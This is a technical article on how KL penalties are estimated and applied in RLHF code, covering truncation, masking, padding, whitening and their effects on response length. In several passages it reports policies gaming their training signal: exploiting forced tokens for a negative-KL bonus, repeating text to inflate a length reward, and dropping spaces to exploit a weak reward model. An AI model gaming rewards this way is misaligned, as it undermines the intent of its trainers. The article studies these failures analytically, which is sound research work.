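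In theory k3 is unbiased, and Amini and colleagues attribute the shortfall to numerical instability. Since k3 equals k1 plus the ratio minus 1, a shortfall of 0.48 means the computed ratios averaged about 0.52 instead of 1. A sample that missed the rarest negative reviews would also have this low average.

Liu and colleagues warn that k3 can have infinite variance and severe bias when the two distributions have different tails or allow different outcomes. For example, if the policy never produces certain tokens, and the reference model gives them a combined probability of 0.1, the average ratio is 0.9 and k3 is on average 0.1 too low at that position.

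Capping k3 limits its largest values, but its average then no longer equals the KL. verl caps each k3 value at 10, which takes effect when the reference model gives a token at least about 14 times the probability the policy does. In the EOS example, the cap reduces a value of 493 to 10, which lowers the average k3 from 0.69 to 0.20.

The cap has a larger effect if k3 is in the loss, because a capped value has no gradient. Almost all of k3's pull towards stopping comes from the rare EOS draw. When the cap removes that draw's gradient, the average pull on the log-odds of stopping falls from 0.499 to 0.0005, so the KL term barely discourages a policy from running well past the point where the reference model would often stop. The library offers a variant, "k3+", which logs k3 but uses the gradient of k2. Its pull is 0.0069, which matches the gradient of the next-token KL.

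### Averaging over the vocabulary

Computing the exact KL at every prefix removes both problems. Each value is an average over all possible next tokens, so it cannot be negative, and a rare sampled token cannot dominate it. In the two-token example, the exact KL is 0.020 at every position, whichever token the policy samples, while a sampled k1 value has a standard deviation of 0.2, ten times the KL it estimates.

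The exact estimator still has some noise on real text because the prefixes are randomly sampled. Amini and colleagues measured a standard deviation of 0.11 for the exact estimator and 0.16 for k1, which is about the same reduction as doubling the number of responses would give.

They found a larger benefit in training. Over five runs with each estimator, reward and KL varied widely with k1 and much less with the exact estimator. They then trained 18 models per estimator with β between 0.01 and 0.1. Of the models that no other model beat on both reward and KL, 76% were trained with the exact estimator, as were 95% of those with a KL below 5. These results come from GPT-2 on a single sentiment task.

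The usual objection to summing over the whole vocabulary is that it takes too much computation. Amini and colleagues reply that the model already calculates a score for every vocabulary item when it generates a token, so the sum doesn't change how the running time grows. Memory is a more practical obstacle, and Sun and colleagues give it as the reason for sampling. With GPT-2's vocabulary, storing every log-probability for a 1,000-token response takes about 200 megabytes per model at four bytes each, compared with 4 kilobytes for only the sampled tokens.

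Putting the exact KL in the reward also loses part of the gradient. The exact KL at a position depends on the prefix and not on the token the policy then picks, so when treated as a constant it gives no reason to prefer one token over another there. The only part of the gradient left comes from the KL at later tokens, and in the stopping example it would again push the stopping probability towards 1. Differentiating the exact KL in the loss loses this later-token part and keeps only the part from each token's own position. The gradient estimator of Amini and colleagues includes both. It differentiates the exact KL at each prefix and adds that KL multiplied by the gradient of the prefix's log-probability, which credits earlier tokens for the divergence that follows them.

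### Which options the libraries offer

| Code | Token values on offer | Placement |
|---|---|---|
| AlpacaFarm, as of 2023 | k1 clipped at zero | reward |
| TRL PPO, version 0.11 | k1 (default), absolute value, squared, full vocabulary | reward |
| TRL PPO, current version | k1 (default), k3 | reward |
| verl | k1, absolute value, k2, k3 capped at 10 | reward or loss |

Hugging Face's older TRL trainer, documented for version 0.11, adjusted β automatically by default, with a target KL of 6. That target suits k1. For 100-token responses like those in the two-token example, the true KL would be 2.0, so the controller would lower β. If the user had switched to absolute values and kept the same target, the measured value would have been 19.9 and the controller would have raised β. The current trainer no longer has the absolute-value and full-vocabulary options, and Hugging Face uses k2 only for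 logging.

verl's *Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO)* lists a full-vocabulary option among the KL loss settings, but the function that computes the penalty raises a "not implemented" error when a user selects it. Engineers who want the exact KL in verl have to write it themselves.

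## End tokens, truncation, padding and forced continuation

All the estimators so far assume that the policy freely sampled every token the code scores and that each response runs to its own EOS. Training code often breaks these assumptions. It may forbid EOS before a minimum length, cut responses off at a maximum length, or pad short ones. The measured KL can then differ greatly from the true KL, and sometimes move in the opposite direction.

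### Tokens the policy would rarely have written

Text generators often have a minimum-length setting, which blocks EOS until the response is long enough. Suppose the minimum is 20 tokens. At every step the policy gives EOS a probability of 0.99 and the reference model gives it 0.01, and the two models agree on the relative probabilities of all other tokens. The generator has to draw one of those other tokens. Their total probability is 0.01 under the policy and 0.99 under the reference model, so each one has a log-ratio of ln(0.01/0.99), or about −4.6.

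The per-token KL terms for twenty forced tokens and a final EOS, which contributes +4.6, add up to about −87 nats. With β = 0.05, the penalty becomes a bonus of 4.4 points. If the policy could stop when it chose, its true KL would be about 4.5 nats and its penalty would be 0.2 points.

Hugging Face warns about this setting in its FAQ on negative KL, but two versions of the warning contradict each other. In the documentation, the policy gives EOS a very low probability and all other tokens very high ones. A forum user, in *Negative KL-divergence RLHF implementation*, quotes a version with the probabilities reversed. The forum version is right, because if the policy gave EOS a probability of 0.01 and the reference model gave it 0.99, each forced token would have a log-ratio of +4.6, and the policy would lose 4.4 points instead of gaining them.

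The FAQ's other sampling example is top-k sampling, which draws only from the $k$ tokens that the policy rates most likely. Both settings restrict the choice to a set of permitted tokens. If the policy gives that set a total probability $P$ and the reference model gives it $Q$, the average log-ratio at that position is

$$\mathbb{E}[\ell_t] = \mathrm{KL}_{\text{permitted}} + \ln\frac{P}{Q},$$

where $\mathrm{KL}_{\text{permitted}}$ compares the two models after rescaling their probabilities on the permitted set to sum to one. The last term has no lower limit.

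Suppose $k$ is 50. The policy gives each of its 50 most likely tokens a probability of 0.001 and spreads the other 0.95 thinly over the rest of a large vocabulary. The reference model gives each of the same 50 tokens 0.018. Tokens are sampled only from these 50, so the text reads as it would if the policy had given them all of its probability. But each token has a log-ratio of −2.9, so a 100-token response gets a bonus of 14.5 points.

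A measured KL of −87 nats is easy to notice, but smaller errors can leave the total positive and plausible. If the policy gives EOS a probability of 0.2 at each forced position and the reference model gives it 0.1, the 20 forced tokens contribute −2.4 nats. In a 200-token response with 0.02 nats of drift per token, the measured KL is then about 1.6 instead of 4.0.

How the error affects training depends on whether k1 is in the loss or the reward. With k1 in the loss, minimising the loss lowers the probability of the forced tokens, and because none of them is EOS, the probability of EOS keeps rising on average. With k1 in the reward, an accurate value model's prediction at a given prefix already includes the bonus, so the token chosen there gets no credit for it. Earlier tokens do get credit for leading to prefixes where the policy gives EOS a higher probability than the reference model does.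 A policy can therefore learn to finish its answer in a few words and receive the bonus on the forced tokens that follow.

The k2 and k3 estimators avoid this problem. In the minimum-length example, k2 gives each forced token a penalty of 10.6 nats and k3 gives it 93.4. When used in the loss, both push the policy away from EOS. Clipping k1 at zero would also remove the bonus, but it would introduce the bias described in the previous section.

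Hugging Face recommends turning off the minimum length, top-k sampling and top-p sampling (which keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to p). If a task needs a minimum length, the code can remove EOS from both models' distributions at the forced positions before it computes the log-ratios. In the example above, each forced token then has a log-ratio of zero, and only the final EOS adds to the total.

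### What a length limit leaves out

The same recommended settings include a maximum of 32 new tokens, which is only an example value, but every training run needs some limit. A truncated response contributes its log-ratios up to the cut and nothing after it. By the chain rule, the missing part is a sum of next-token KLs, none of which can be negative. The expected sum is therefore at most the true KL over full responses. (A single response can go either way, because the log-ratios after the cut may add up to a negative number.)

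The gap can be large if the policy stops less often than the reference model. In the earlier stopping example, the reference model stops with probability 0.01 and the policy's word choice adds 0.02 nats per token. The table compares two policies in this example under a 200-token limit.

| | Policy stops with probability 0.01 | Policy stops with probability 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| Truncated responses | 13% | 82% |
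| True KL of full responses | 1.98 | 26.7 |
| Expected sum up to the limit | 1.71 | 4.85 |

The true KL rises more than thirteenfold, while the measured KL rises slightly less than threefold. Most of the increase comes from text that the policy never generates during training.

Whether this matters depends on how people will use the model. If the deployed model has the same 200-token limit, the expected sum up to the limit is the exact KL for the truncated text that users see. If the deployed model can write 2,000 tokens, nothing in training has measured or penalised its drift after the first 200. The policy doesn't gain by moving its divergence past the training limit, because text it never writes can't raise its score.

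### A low score for responses without EOS

Huang and colleagues trained their reward model to predict preferences only from its output at the EOS token, so a summary truncated before EOS has no defined score. In their printed example, the model outputs 0.65 at EOS and values between −7 and −2 at most other tokens.

The usual remedy is the "EOS trick", which gives unfinished responses a low score. Huang and colleagues believe that OpenAI's summarisation code replaced the score with −1, because every summary from its published model ended with EOS within 48 tokens. Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) used a large negative score, such as −10, to train a 13-billion-parameter chat model in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*. Hugging Face's PPO trainer in TRL subtracts a fixed amount from the score, 1.0 in its examples, instead of replacing it.

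The replacement score works only if it is lower than the scores of finished responses. Huang and colleagues shifted their reward model so that human-written summaries averaged zero, but on their two example prompts, finished summaries from the model before reinforcement learning scored −3.4 and −4.0. A policy that wrote such summaries would score higher by running past the limit and receiving −1. A replacement score of −10 avoids this. Subtracting a penalty also keeps unfinished responses below their original score, but that score comes from a token the reward model was not trained on.

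The trick can conflict with the KL penalty, because finishing in time may require the policy to use EOS where the reference model seldom would. With β = 0.05, one point of score offsets 20 nats of KL. In the exact solution of the KL-regularised objective, a one-point penalty therefore multiplies the probability of every truncated response by $e^{-20}$, or about two billionths.

The earlier minimum of $\ln(1/p)$ nats also applies to finishing. In the stopping example, the reference model finishes within 200 tokens with probability 0.87, so a policy that always finishes has a KL of at least 0.14 nats. At β = 0.05, the KL penalty for that minimum is 0.007 points, while the EOS trick's one-point penalty lowers the reference model's average score by 0.13 points. Even if the reference model finished only one response in a million, the minimum KL penalty for always finishing would be 0.69 points,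 still less than the one-point EOS penalty. At this β, the EOS penalty therefore nearly always outweighs the KL penalty for finishing. Ivison and colleagues also used β = 0.05 and allowed 1,024 tokens, but their EOS trick used −10, and each ten-point difference in score offsets the KL penalty on 200 nats.

A fixed penalty for truncation treats all responses within the limit alike, but it can still shorten responses much more than the limit requires. *DLER* (2025) reports a run that gave truncated responses a reward of zero, with a limit of 4,000 tokens and 16 responses per prompt. The average length settled at about 2,000 tokens. On many prompts, all 16 responses were truncated and earned zero, so the policy learned nothing from those prompts. It learned mostly from prompts it could already answer briefly. If such a run also has a KL penalty, its summed KL may fall because the responses are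 shorter, even though the KL penalty did not shorten them.

*DAPO* (2025) replaces the sudden penalty with a gradual one. Responses of up to 16,384 tokens have no deduction. The deduction then grows steadily by about 0.00024 points per token, reaching one point after another 4,096 tokens.

### Masking truncated responses

Penalising every truncated response can punish sound reasoning that ran out of space. *DAPO* therefore also tests "overlong filtering", which masks the loss of truncated responses. Masking raised a 32-billion-parameter model's accuracy on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition from 30% to 36%. But *DAPO* drops the KL penalty because the model is supposed to move far from its starting point in this kind of training, so the paper doesn't show how to treat the KL of a masked response.

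Masking truncated responses in TRL also removes their KL penalty. Hugging Face's GRPO trainer, *grpo_trainer.py*, sets the mask to zero for every token of a truncated response. It adds β times k3 to the reward term at each token before multiplying by the mask, so truncated responses lose both terms. The logged KL uses the same mask and therefore covers only finished responses. Hugging Face's *TRL documentation* gives the usual recipe, which combines the mask with β = 0 to reproduce DAPO, so there is no KL penalty for the mask to remove.

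Other training code sets only the credit for truncated responses to zero and leaves their tokens in the loss. *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (He, Liu and colleagues, 2025) calls this an advantage mask, and *Breaking Training Bottlenecks* (2026), on training models to write code, describes truncation masking in the same way. The KL penalty still applies to these responses if it is a term in the loss, but if it is in the reward, it is already part of the credit and is set to zero too.

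| Treatment of a truncated response | Score | KL in the loss | KL in the reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low fixed score (EOS trick) | low | stays | stays |
| Credit set to zero | no effect | stays | goes |
| All tokens masked from the loss | no direct effect | goes | goes |

Keeping the KL term while removing the reward term makes the KL penalty relatively stronger. If a batch has three finished responses of 100 tokens each and one truncated at 1,000, masking the truncated response's advantage leaves the reward term on 300 tokens and the KL term on 1,300. He and colleagues describe the same effect in a related case, where every response to a prompt earns the same reward. These responses have zero advantage but can still affect the KL loss, which may make training less stable, so they drop them.

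Removing both terms causes a different problem, because the finished responses are not a fair sample of what the policy writes. The stopping example with a 200-token limit shows how much the choice of responses matters.

| Average per response | Policy stops with probability 0.01 | Policy stops with probability 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| True KL of full responses | 1.98 | 26.7 |
| k1 sum, all responses up to the limit | 1.71 | 4.85 |
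| k1 sum, finished responses only | 1.36 | 0.49 |
| k3 sum, finished responses only | 1.36 | 8.6 |

With k1, the masked figure falls by almost two thirds while the true KL rises more than thirteenfold. Every finished response contains an EOS, which this policy produces only a tenth as often as the reference model, so each one includes a log-ratio of −2.3. The truncated responses would have balanced these negative values, but the mask discards them. With k3, the same EOS contributes +6.7, so the masked figure is higher than the unmasked one. With either estimator, the masked average does not estimate the KL between the two models.

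The mask also changes what k3 in the loss can correct. It keeps all the sampled EOS tokens, which supply most of k3's pull towards stopping. But only about a tenth of the tokens this policy writes are in finished responses, so the other nine tenths no longer pull its wording back towards the reference model. If the policy never ended its responses, the mask would remove the whole KL term.

Masked responses can still affect the others, because TRL includes their rewards when it computes the group's average and standard deviation. Suppose a group has one correct answer with a reward of one, and one wrong answer and two truncated ones with rewards of zero. The correct answer gets a credit of 1.5 and the wrong one gets −0.5. Without the truncated answers, the credits would be 0.71 and −0.71.

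The default loss type also keeps tokens from truncated responses in the divisor. In the batch with three finished responses and one truncated at 1,000 tokens, the code divides by 1,300, although only 300 tokens contribute to the loss. The finished responses then have less than a quarter of the weight they would have under the formula in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), which leaves truncated responses out of the divisor. This weakens the reward and the KL penalty by the same factor.

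Several experiments suggest that masking truncated responses lets responses grow to lengths at which they are truncated and a masked KL term has no effect. *Breaking Training Bottlenecks* reports that masking more of the truncated responses made length grow faster and settle closer to the limit, and that masking 30% of them affected growth about as much as masking all of them. *Part I* (2025), a comparison of reinforcement learning techniques for reasoning, also finds longer responses with filtering when the limit is 20,000 tokens. In its runs on instruction-tuned models, a growing share of the overlong responses repeated themselves and failed to stop.

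The effect of filtering out truncated responses on accuracy depends on the stage of training. *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* (2025), which raises the length limit in stages, finds that filtering stabilises training and improves results while the limit is tight, but that training works better without it in the last stage, when the limit is 32,000 tokens. He et al. found that masking truncated responses in an early stage gave no later advantage, while penalising them made the model use fewer tokens. Their final recipe uses neither a mask nor a KL loss. These results mainly concern the reward term, so they show how response length changes when nothing penalises it, but not how a KL penalty would affect that change.

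### Padding and text after EOS

Code usually stores a batch of responses as a rectangular array, so it has to fill the space after each short response. It can use real sampled tokens or a special padding token, and the two affect the KL differently.

According to Huang and colleagues, OpenAI's summarisation code always sampled 48 tokens, even after an EOS, and then replaced everything after the first EOS with padding. If the code had scored the original samples, it would have measured the KL between distributions over 48-token strings, which is never less than the KL between distributions over responses. Stopping early would not have reduced the number of terms. The penalty would have included drift in the discarded tokens, but the policy could not have made the expected total negative.

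The policy never samples padding tokens, but they can still affect the penalty. The forum user's version of the FAQ, in *Negative KL-divergence RLHF implementation*, includes a warning that a model can learn to give padding very low probabilities unless the code masks or removes it. Suppose a 50-token response shares a batch with one of 500 tokens, and the policy gives each padding token 1% less probability than the reference model does. The 450 padding positions add −4.5 nats to the summed KL estimate, which raises the reward by 0.23 points at β = 0.05. Shorter responses have more padding, so they get a larger bonus.

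A correct mask removes the prompt, the padding and any samples after the first EOS, but keeps that EOS. In NVIDIA's *Padding in NeMo RL*, a guide to another training library, the log-probabilities are zero at prompt and padding positions. If both models' values are zero there, the log-ratio and all three estimators are zero too, so these positions add nothing to the sum. An average must also be divided by the number of tokens the mask keeps. If a 100-token response with a total of 5 nats sits in an array 1,000 tokens wide, dividing by the width gives 0.005 nats per token instead of 0.05.

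When the EOS token also serves as padding, code that finds padding by looking for that token masks the real EOS too. In the stopping example where the policy stops twice as often as the reference model, the true KL is 1.18 nats, and the EOS token contributes ln 2, or 0.69. Masking it reduces the measured KL to 0.48. With k1 in the reward, the reward also no longer penalizes the policy for using EOS too often.

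The mistake is worse in supervised fine-tuning, the earlier stage in which the model learns to imitate example responses. Huang and colleagues explain that if EOS is masked as padding at this stage, the model never learns to end a summary and often continues without stopping, so they use a separate padding token.

Such a model usually becomes the reference model for reinforcement learning, where it increases the KL penalty for stopping. If it gives EOS a probability of 0.00001 at the end of a good summary and the policy gives it 0.5, the log-ratio is 10.8 nats and the policy loses 0.54 points whenever it stops there. A similar penalty arises in distillation if the teacher and student use different EOS tokens. Huang and colleagues found that fine-tuned models differ from the pre-trained one mostly at the start of a summary and at the end, where they add EOS.

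Hugging Face nevertheless recommends using EOS as padding during generation, since most models of this type have no padding token. This is safe if the code builds the mask from each response's length, as the GRPO trainer in Hugging Face's TRL does. The trainer first creates a mask with a one for every generated token, including EOS, then adds the padding and marks it with zeros.

### Whitened rewards and length

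Even if the mask is correct, a later rescaling of the rewards can create an incentive to change length. Whitening subtracts the batch mean from each value and divides by the standard deviation. Huang and colleagues print the version that Ziegler and colleagues applied to token rewards, which adds the mean back at the end. If the token rewards have mean μ and standard deviation σ, a reward $r_t$ becomes

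$$r_t' = \frac{r_t-\mu}{\sigma}+\mu = \frac{1}{\sigma}\Big(r_t-\mu(1-\sigma)\Big).$$

Dividing by σ rescales the score and the KL penalty together, so β keeps its effect. But reward whitening also subtracts $\mu(1-\sigma)$ from every token's reward, measured on the original reward scale, so it acts like a length penalty.

Its sign depends on the rewards. The examples below assume that all responses in a batch have 40 tokens and the same score, and they ignore the much smaller KL penalties.

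| Score at EOS | μ | σ | Penalty per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3.4 | −0.085 | 0.53 | −0.040 |
| 2.87 | 0.072 | 0.45 | +0.040 |
| 8 | 0.200 | 1.25 | −0.050 |

A positive value favours shorter responses and a negative value favours longer ones. The first two scores come from Huang and colleagues' example summaries, before and after PPO. If these scores are typical, whitening encourages longer summaries early in training and shorter ones once the average reward becomes positive. The later penalty of 0.04 points per token is forty times the KL penalty for a drift of 0.02 nats per token at β = 0.05.

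Without adding the mean back, the penalty would be μ per token, or 0.072 in the second row. Adding it back cancels only a fraction σ of this penalty, which here is 45%.

Huang and colleagues compared PPO runs with and without reward whitening. Whitening produced shorter summaries, as the formula predicts for the later part of training, and GPT-3.5 preferred them less often. Preference rates were about the same for summaries of similar length, which suggests that whitening mainly changed length. However, the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the constant, because whitening also changes the scale of the rewards that the value model has to learn.

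The incentive also depends on how the code handles padding. The printed function has no mask, so it also assigns the constant to padding positions. If the code counted those positions in the reward-to-go, every response would receive the constant 53 times, whatever its length, and the incentive would disappear.

Reward whitening is off by default in Hugging Face's TRL PPO trainer. Ivison and colleagues whiten only the advantages, which are the credits left after subtracting the value model's prediction. Subtracting a constant from every token's credit has no average effect on a freely sampled policy, for the same reason that k1 in the loss has none. Engineers can rescale the rewards themselves without adding a constant by dividing by σ and not subtracting the mean.

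## What reward-based training runs show

In published training runs, response length often changes with the KL penalty. Most experiments compare two values of β under a single aggregation rule. The reward and the policy loss also affect length, so these comparisons show that β can affect it but rarely show why.

### A larger β with the sum in the reward

Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, trained a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model with PPO in TRL, which sums k1 over each response and subtracts it from the reward. They compared β = 0.04 with β = 0.12, expecting a policy closer to its starting model to keep closer to its starting length. Values above 0.12 hampered training. (If the runs kept the default controller of TRL's older trainer, these were only starting values.)

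A separate experiment used a score based only on length instead of the reward model. A response earned 1 point at a target length and proportionally less the further its length was from the target. The table gives average lengths in tokens.

| Dataset | Starting model | Reward model, β = 0.04 | Reward model, β = 0.12 | Target of length score | Length score, with KL | Length score, no KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
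| WebGPT (general questions) | 100 | 230 | 120 | 156 | 118 | 167 |
| Stack (technical questions) | 203 | 257 | 250 | 250 | 252 | 248 |
| RLCD (conversations) | 59 | 94 | 97 | 120 | 98 | 163 |

With the reward model, tripling β removed 110 of the 130 tokens that training had added on WebGPT, but none on RLCD. The Stack results are weak evidence either way, because the starting model's answers were already close to the length limit. In every case, the policy still wrote longer responses than the starting model.

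The larger β also reduced the reward gained from training. On WebGPT, the average reward rose from −0.45 to 0.25 with the smaller β but only to −0.06 with the larger one, so some of the difference in length may just mean that the policy had changed less overall. Singhal and colleagues also sorted responses into 20-token length bands and measured the share of the reward gain that remained within bands. With the larger β, this share rose from 2% to 15% on WebGPT but fell from 27% to 19% on RLCD, so a stronger penalty did not reliably shift training from length to content.

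The length-only score gives a cleaner comparison because only length earned reward. On WebGPT and RLCD, the policy's responses were well short of the target length with a KL penalty and exceeded it without one.

Even so, β = 0.04 looks too small to explain the WebGPT result if training reached the exact solution. A 156-token response scores 0.36 points more than a 100-token one, which is equivalent to 9 nats at this β. The exact solution would therefore multiply the longer response's probability, relative to the shorter one's, by about 8,000. Unless the starting model hardly ever wrote 156-token responses, the average length should have ended up much nearer the target than 118. Training may not have converged. Unrewarded drift could also have held length down, but each extra token would have had to add about 0.16 nats of KL to cancel the 0.0064 points it added to the score.

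### Reward models that favour length

Learned reward models often give longer responses higher scores, so a policy's responses can get longer regardless of how its KL is computed. Singhal and colleagues measured the correlation between reward and length among eight responses to the same prompt. It averaged 0.72 on WebGPT, 0.55 on Stack and 0.67 on RLCD.

On Stack they then balanced the preference data so that longer answers were not preferred more often than shorter ones. Scores from the reward model trained on this data had a correlation of −0.09 with length. Changing the reward model was enough to reverse PPO's effect on length, from lengthening answers by 54 tokens to shortening them by 55. The judges preferred the shorter answers.

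*Zero Reinforcement Learning Towards General Domains* (2025) reports a similar problem in newer training, where the policy reasons before it answers. In its runs without a length penalty, final answers grew rapidly while the reasoning stayed about the same length, which suggests that the policy was exploiting a preference for long answers.

### Short reference models and long ones

A KL penalty keeps the policy near the reference model, and this alone limits how much longer responses get when the reward favours longer responses than the reference model writes. It should also limit how much they shorten when the reward favours shorter ones.

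Suppose the reference model writes 100-token and 300-token responses equally often, and the only difference in score is that one length gets 0.1 points more. The table gives the average response length at the exact solution.

| | β = 0.04 | β = 0.12 |
|---|---|---|
| Long responses score 0.1 more | 285 | 239 |
| Short responses score 0.1 more | 115 | 161 |

In both rows, the larger β moves the average length towards the reference model's 200. An experimenter who saw only the upper row might conclude that KL penalties shorten responses.

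Two 2025 experiments resemble the upper row. In *MT-R1-Zero*, Feng, Cao and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to reason about a sentence and then translate it. They used GRPO with k3, and did three runs with β = 0.01 and three with β = 0. Their formula computes k3 once for the whole response, but they trained with verl, which computes it for each token and, by default, averages over tokens. Without the KL term, length first dropped, then fluctuated and drifted upwards. They concluded that the penalty constrained length, and set β to 0 in their final recipe so that the policy could explore different lengths.

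Longer reasoning did little to improve the translations. Much of the gain in quality came before step 400 of roughly 1,600, when length had not yet grown much. A policy trained to translate without first reasoning did about as well.

*Time-R1* (2025), a paper on reasoning about time, also reports longer responses and similar test scores when the GRPO KL coefficient is 0.0001 instead of 0.001. In both experiments the KL term is in the loss, where k3 does not reward ending early. The KL penalty is therefore more likely to limit length by pulling the policy towards the reference model than by letting it avoid penalties on later tokens.

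*Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (Lian, 2025) reports the opposite result. Lian trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen chat model on Countdown, a game of combining numbers to reach a target. The GRPO formula puts the k3 estimate of KL in the loss and averages it within each response. As the penalty coefficient β decreased, responses got shorter, and some gave an answer with no reasoning. A stronger penalty kept the model writing out its reasoning, as the reference model does.

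Lian attributes short responses to the sequence mean in the policy loss, which favours them. That can't be the only cause, because a DAPO run with a token mean, two responses per prompt and no KL penalty also produced noticeably short responses.

*Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?* (2026) provides similar evidence from an experiment with an explicit length penalty, using pairs of constructions that express the same thing at different lengths. As the length penalty increased, policies moved to the shorter construction, quickly without a KL penalty and more gradually with one. With neither penalty, the choice of construction could still drift a long way, with the final preference for the shorter one ranging from 0% to 100% depending on the random seed.

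One result in *Few-Shot Vision-Language Reasoning for Satellite Imagery via Verifiable Rewards* (2025) fits neither pattern. A GRPO run with β = 0.04 produced long, often nonsensical responses for about 200 steps and then abruptly recovered, while a run with β = 0.001 stayed stable. If the KL was in the loss, as is usual in GRPO, ordinary instability is a likelier cause than padding to dilute an averaged KL, because the gradient did not reward padding.

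These results support the explanation that the penalty anchors the policy to the reference model. They do not settle whether a summed penalty also creates pressure to shorten responses. That pressure should appear with k1 in the reward, and the experiments of Singhal and colleagues started from short responses, so their results fit both explanations.

### Length effects of the policy loss

The part of the loss that carries the reward can change response length even when β = 0. Fatemi, Rafiee and colleagues (*Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning*, 2025) used PPO to train a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model on four olympiad problems that it never solved. Every response earned −0.5, yet responses grew longer as the policy loss fell.

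They explain this with the way PPO spreads a final reward over earlier tokens. At their setting, λ = 0.95, the share shrinks by 5% with each step back from the end. For a long response of $T$ tokens, the average loss is roughly proportional to

$$-\frac{R}{T(1-\lambda)},$$

where $R$ is the final reward minus the value model's last prediction. If $R$ is negative, the loss is positive and gets smaller as $T$ grows.

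The code treats the length of a sampled response as a constant, so a smaller loss at greater length does not by itself make a policy write more. The uneven credit affects length more directly. A token 100 places before the end receives only 0.6% of the final token's share of $R$, so nearly all the blame for a wrong answer falls on its last tokens, including EOS. Training then makes the policy less likely to stop there. For a correct answer the sign reverses, so the policy learns to stop sooner.

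In GRPO, the sequence mean also makes updates depend on length, because it gives each token of a short response more weight. Fatemi and colleagues conclude that GRPO favours short correct answers and long wrong ones. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) argues that this bias is minor in GRPO, because correct and incorrect responses roughly balance within a step. It finds a larger effect in GSPO, a variant that uses one probability ratio per response.

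The token mean has a different problem, which *Balanced Aggregation* (2026) attributes to correct and incorrect answers having different average lengths. If four correct answers have 500 tokens each and four incorrect ones have 1,500 each, the incorrect answers get three times the total weight because they contain three times as many tokens.

Changing a library's loss type is therefore a poor test of KL aggregation, since the setting often affects the reward term too.

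### A run with no reward signal

Fatemi and colleagues also came close to testing the KL term alone by training the same model with GRPO on four unsolvable problems. Every reward was zero, so every advantage was zero and only the KL term remained in the loss. The model soon produced outputs of fewer than 80 tokens. The researchers suggest that shorter responses incur a lower KL penalty.

That explanation is incomplete. If the policy began as a copy of the reference model, its KL was already zero, and shorter responses couldn't lower it. With k3 in the loss, the gradient for every token was also zero at that point, so something else must have changed the policy first. One possible cause is rounding error, which the Adam optimiser can turn into updates of ordinary size because it rescales gradients by their recent magnitude. Once the policy had changed, k3 should have pushed its stopping probability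 back towards the reference model's.

The paper doesn't give β, the KL estimator or the rule for combining per-token values, so it is hard to tell what the KL term rewarded. Its figure caption describes a collapse in the minimum response length, which is weaker evidence than a collapse in the average would be.

A companion experiment used eight problems that the model learned to solve every time. The advantages again went to zero, so the KL term mainly drove the updates, but this time Fatemi and colleagues report stalled progress rather than a collapse. On test problems, response length fell in the first half of training and fluctuated in the second. If the KL term generally favoured short responses, length should have kept falling.

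### Offsetting the KL charge on long reasoning

Ye, Pham and colleagues (2025) make the most explicit case that a KL penalty discourages long reasoning, in *On the Emergence of Thinking in LLMs I*. They trained with PPO and put summed k1 in the reward. They argue that because the next-token KL is never negative, longer responses get a lower total reward, which could stop the policy from learning to reason at length. They therefore added a reward of $-C/T$, where $C$ is a positive constant, with a weight of 0.2 against 0.8 for a correct answer.

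At the exact solution a summed penalty has no preferred length, so their argument applies only to drift that earns no reward.

The added reward can offset the KL penalty on such drift only over part of the length range. Lengthening a response from 100 to 200 tokens adds $0.001C$ to the weighted reward, while lengthening it from 1,000 to 1,100 adds about 1/55 as much. If the drift per token is constant, both increases add the same KL penalty.

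Ye and colleagues compared runs with and without the length reward. With only a reward for correct answers, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's responses did not get longer on mathematics. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's responses got longer on mathematics but not on programming. Adding the length reward led to longer responses in all three settings.

Qwen's mathematical answers grew longer under a summed penalty, so such a penalty does not necessarily prevent long reasoning. The other two cases are consistent with the argument but do not confirm it, because a direct reward for length should lengthen responses whether or not the KL penalty was keeping them short. Varying β would have tested the argument, but none of the runs did this.

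Some models increased their length reward by repeating text. A summed KL penalty does little to prevent this, because the reference model also assigns high probability to repeated text. Ye and colleagues therefore also tried a reward in which GPT-4o judged the creativity and effort of the reasoning.

### Words run together

A policy can also change the structure of its text in a way that raises its KL. Two of Huang and colleagues' summarisation policies left out spaces, writing text such as "Opinionsandadvicewouldbegreatlyappreciated". Their summed KLs were about 50 and 85 nats, which is at least 0.9 and 1.6 nats per token, since summaries had at most 53 tokens.

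Even after the KL penalty was subtracted, these policies ended with a higher total reward than those from the other runs. The reward model was unreliable, as reward models of this size matched GPT-3.5's preferences only about 40% of the time, compared with 73% and 77% for the two larger sizes.

If the summaries used all 53 tokens, averaging the per-token penalties instead of summing them, with the same β, would have subtracted only 0.05 and 0.08 points rather than about 2.5 and 4.25. Summing did not prevent the change, but it penalized the change heavily and made it easy to see in the log.

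### The measurements that are missing

A study needs to report summed KL, mean KL and response length for the same runs to show whether a policy has moved closer to its reference model or only changed its length. Lian comes closest among these studies, with curves for KL and length at several values of β, but uses only one KL measure. As β rose, that measure fell substantially and responses got longer. If the measure was a mean over tokens, as in the GRPO formula, the longer responses would have lowered it somewhat even if the total KL per response had not fallen.

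Recipes without a KL term, now common in reasoning work, can serve as controls because any change in length must come from something other than a KL penalty. *iGRPO* reports only small differences in score across several values of β. The best score, 70.23%, came at β = 0.0001, but the recipe uses β = 0 to save computation. Feng and colleagues saw length drift upward without KL, so that drift came from the reward and the policy loss, not from the policy diluting its penalty.

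### An experiment that would isolate the effect

A direct test would keep the reward, starting model and policy loss fixed and change only how the code combines the per-token KL values. The reward should include the KL penalty, estimated with k1, so that training credits a policy for the divergence it avoids later. The policy loss should use a fixed divisor, and the code should not divide rewards by the group's standard deviation, because that can cancel the KL coefficient β.

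The coefficients also need to match. If the starting model's responses average 200 tokens, a coefficient of 0.05 on the sum gives a 200-token response the same penalty as a coefficient of 10 on the sequence mean. Using 0.05 for both would mostly compare a strong penalty with a weak one. A third group of runs with no KL penalty would show how the reward alone affects length.

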